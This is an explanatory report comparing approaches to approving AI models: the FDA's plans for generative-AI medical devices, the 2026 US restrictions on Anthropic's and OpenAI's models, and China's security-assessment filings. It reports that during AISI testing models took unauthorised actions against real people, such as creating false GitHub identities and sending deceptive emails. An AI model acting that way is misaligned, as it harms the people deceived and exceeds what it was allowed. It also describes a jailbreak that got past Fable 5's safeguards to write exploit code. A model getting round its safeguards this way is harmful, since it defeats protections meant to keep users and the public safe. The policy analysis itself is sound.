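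The FDA does not expect to require a new study every time. When a question has no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. The company would periodically repeat the exam, ask clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. It could also agree on some future changes with the FDA in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", and then make them without a new application.

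Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before sale examines one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would save money under the trade, but the argument is still good for devices that harm one patient at a time and whose makers can withdraw them. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help cause an epidemic. The FDA may also be slow to adopt the idea. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar trade, and says the agency has been reluctant to make it.

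Many of these devices would run on a model from another company, such as OpenAI. The FDA proposes to test the finished device and does not plan to approve the model separately. But the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on how the model works, where its training data came from, its known medical failures, and how the developer will announce updates. Any device maker with the developer's permission could then refer to the file in its application. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a maker of drug capsules telling the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company.

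The FDA doubts that developers have much incentive to submit such a file. An AI agency could require the file and share it with other regulators, such as those for hospitals, banking and aviation, who could then consult one set of evidence about a model instead of each trying to get it from the developer.

Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how companies should decide what counts as good enough, which they need to know before they can set pass marks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would want at each level of risk, and that formal guidance could be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and important guidance followed only several years later. Frontier developers would release many generations of models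 in that time.

### What a fixed use makes possible

An AI agency could borrow much of this. It could require developers to agree on pass marks before testing, use independent graders and approve a range of updates in advance. It could test a model with its safeguards on, as the FDA would, and also with them off, as AISI did. Developers could run a new model silently alongside the old one, much like OpenAI's replayed conversations but with current requests.

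An agency would find a frontier model harder to judge than a chatbot for chest pain, mainly because the chatbot has a clear purpose. The FDA can identify the chatbot's users, decide what a good answer is, and treat any departure from its purpose as a fault. It can also compare the chatbot with a clinician, whom patients would otherwise ask. A frontier model has no single purpose, so an agency could not identify faults in the same way. And if the question is whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, there is no acceptable level of professional performance to compare it with.

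A good score on one task is also weaker evidence of ability at other tasks for an AI model than for a doctor. Someone who passes a difficult cardiology exam can almost certainly count the pills in a bottle. Bengio and colleagues found that leading AI systems could answer expert science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture. This makes test results less reassuring for a frontier model, which is also used for far more kinds of task than a medical device.

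The FDA's approach also leaves out general chatbots that people already consult about their health, unless their makers market them as medical devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that this was one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. In one study, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for their mental health.

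## What happened when governments controlled releases

In the summer of 2026 the US government held back the release of two companies' frontier models, although it had no agency for approving models and had published no test for them to pass. Since 2023, China has formally required companies to pass a security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public.

### The executive order of 2 June

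The American episode began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and restricted access to it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from late that month the company worked with several White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as they developed an executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that Google and Microsoft also agreed in May to let the government examine their models.

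Trump called off the signing of the May draft, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some people in the industry had wanted the draft's 90 days of government access cut to 14, and the final order set the period at 30. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

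*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June and the White House published, told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could pick those partners together with officials. The government would therefore get access before even the first outside customers.

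Clause 3(c) states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already had by law. The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a company that thought the voluntary system had become compulsory could not sue based on clause 3(c). Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

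### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

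On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, which *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes as a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

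The government has not published the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought the concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

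Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the directive followed within about a day.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If this is correct, the government took Fable 5 off the market for something people could easily do with models that stayed on sale.

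A jailbreak that produces a harmless answer might also produce a harmful one. Officials who had just heard of such a jailbreak on a Friday had some reason to act before they knew what else it could do. Anthropic says this one could not produce anything worse, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check the claim against Amazon's findings or the government's analysis.

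Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the shutdown harder to explain, since the old safeguards had prompted it.

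On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but, as noted in a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded any power Congress had granted. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

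The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but he doesn't rest his argument on it. The known facts are consistent with either retaliation or an honest overreaction to a report from a well-informed company.

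### GPT-5.6 and the disputed green light

In the next case, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

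OpenAI complied the next day, and about 20 organisations got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who defend computer systems and from other users.

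CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, according to another Axios source, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI's and the official's accounts could both be literally true, since a request has no legal force. But OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its two best models on a Friday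 afternoon, and had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, which a customer challenged in court | None; a request |
| Evidence the public has seen | Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings | OpenAI's own test results, and an unnamed source's description |
| Standard for restricting the model | Not published | Not published |
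| What changed before release | A new classifier | "Many changes", according to Altman |
| Time restricted | 18 days | 13 days |

The reviews seem to have concentrated on whether people could misuse the models, but a model can pass such a review and show a different danger within weeks. In July, while AISI was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen the same behaviour.

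### The framework that nobody outside could read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system. They finished on time, at the start of August, but did not publish the framework. The order had classified the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official explained that the White House doesn't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

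The public knows about the framework only through people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. Models with published weights are exempt. Several officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge.

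The exemption leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it also worries some American developers of open models, because customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the framework.

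One reported term goes further than the order by requiring a company, during the 30-day review, to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit its own employees' access. If strictly enforced, this would delay internal deployment as well as release, much like the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. But companies were to submit models as close to launch as possible, and by then their staff may have been using them for months.

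Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer, who opposes licensing, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would give oversight to the Commerce Department, wanted a civilian agency that people can see and question.

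### September to December

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

The accord that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September added no rules about government intervention. According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it contains no penalties and names no agency to check compliance. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the accord, partly because the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises, but complained that the industry still didn't know when, how or on what grounds the government could step in. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals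 to build a data centre than to release a model trained in it.

The government's own testing centre weakened over the same months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, whose new name included the phrase "super intelligence", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that politicians would alter or mute its findings.

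By early December Congress had still neither given the government the power to hold back models nor limited how it used the powers it already had. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but he expects faster progress, because of Trump's veto, on narrower measures that both parties like, such as better protection against the theft of model weights.

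### Licensing without law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The main risk it identifies is what a president could do in secret. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done anything like this, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders might never find out.

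The Cato Institute, which usually opposes the kind of regulation the Center for American Progress favours, also considers the informal system worse than a formal one. It points out that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted, and that the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

Both think tanks also present the export controls as a punishment for companies that don't cooperate. This doesn't fit Anthropic's case well, because the company had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and had helped officials while they worked on the order. Its treatment is more troubling for a voluntary system, because cooperating did not protect it. OpenAI's later compliance is better evidence of an implicit threat, although OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the directive.

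Rasser draws the opposite lesson from Cato's usual one and wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. Opponents say that companies or politicians would capture such an agency, but in June one company's unpublished claim was enough to get another company's products taken off the market. The agency would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to investigate and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The agency would carry the burden of proof, unlike the FDA, and courts could review its decisions.

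This timetable might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, since the shutdown lasted 18 days and Rasser's agency could take 33. But Rasser says a narrow jailbreak might call only for a patch and monitoring, in which case customers could have kept using the model while Anthropic trained its classifier. Officials would also have had to show their evidence to someone who could reject it.

### China's filing system

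China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt.

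A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, set out the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The company tests itself or hires someone to do it, against a list of 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The 2024 document gives numerical pass marks:

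| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions, some on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

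The last row is a sensible check, because a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the third row. But samples this small reveal only common failures. By the 3/*n* rule, even a model that refused all 300 forbidden questions might answer about 1 in 100 such questions in use, and the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. The document also tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these, and a model that was excellent at hacking could meet every number in the table.

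The company submits its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the local branch of the regulator, which can run its own tests of the service before the national office decides. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, as part of the first group the government allowed. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

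By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had listed 302 generative AI services that had passed its assessment, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. A company that builds a product on a model that has already passed can usually register locally instead, so one assessment can support many products. The CAC doesn't publish which services fail or how long each assessment takes, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or a typical delay.

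### Delay, predictability and political pressure

The American delays were short. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, an 18-day delay takes up about 15 percent of the model's time as the developer's best, which is expensive but unlikely to determine which developer leads. The number of models matters more than the length of these delays, because cabinet secretaries took part in the talks over both cases and could not do so for every release by every developer. China handles hundreds of services because it has a routine process, but one that takes months would cost an American developer far more than the June shutdown did.

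A published standard makes a review more predictable, but only if officials also explain their decisions. The company in Hangzhou knew the passing scores but still had to guess why it had failed. Anthropic had no published standard to consult, and export controls surprised the whole industry. Anthropic had tested its safeguards for a month with government help, but learned only after the launch that they were not good enough.

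In China, the assessment is partly meant to exert political control, and the company is supposed to know that. In the United States, outsiders can't rule out a political purpose. If Lutnick's letter rested on sound evidence, the easiest way to answer the suspicion of revenge would have been to publish a version without the dangerous details. Keeping the evidence secret makes a bad decision harder to challenge, but it also prevents officials from showing that a decision was justified.

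The American and Chinese systems are poor evidence about the agency that most supporters of approval want, which would publish its standard before the first application, give written reasons, and answer to a court that could overrule it. The American system had none of these features. China has a published standard, but it mostly concerns speech, and the regulator answers to the Communist Party. Neither system shows whether such an agency would catch dangerous models, because nobody knows what harm, if any, the restrictions prevented.

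The Americans tried only the technical review part of the idea, and it went fairly well. Within 18 days, Anthropic built a new safeguard and a small government team tested it against the old one. If CAISI had done that work before 12 June, under rules both sides could read, Amazon's findings might have led to a patch instead of a shutdown.
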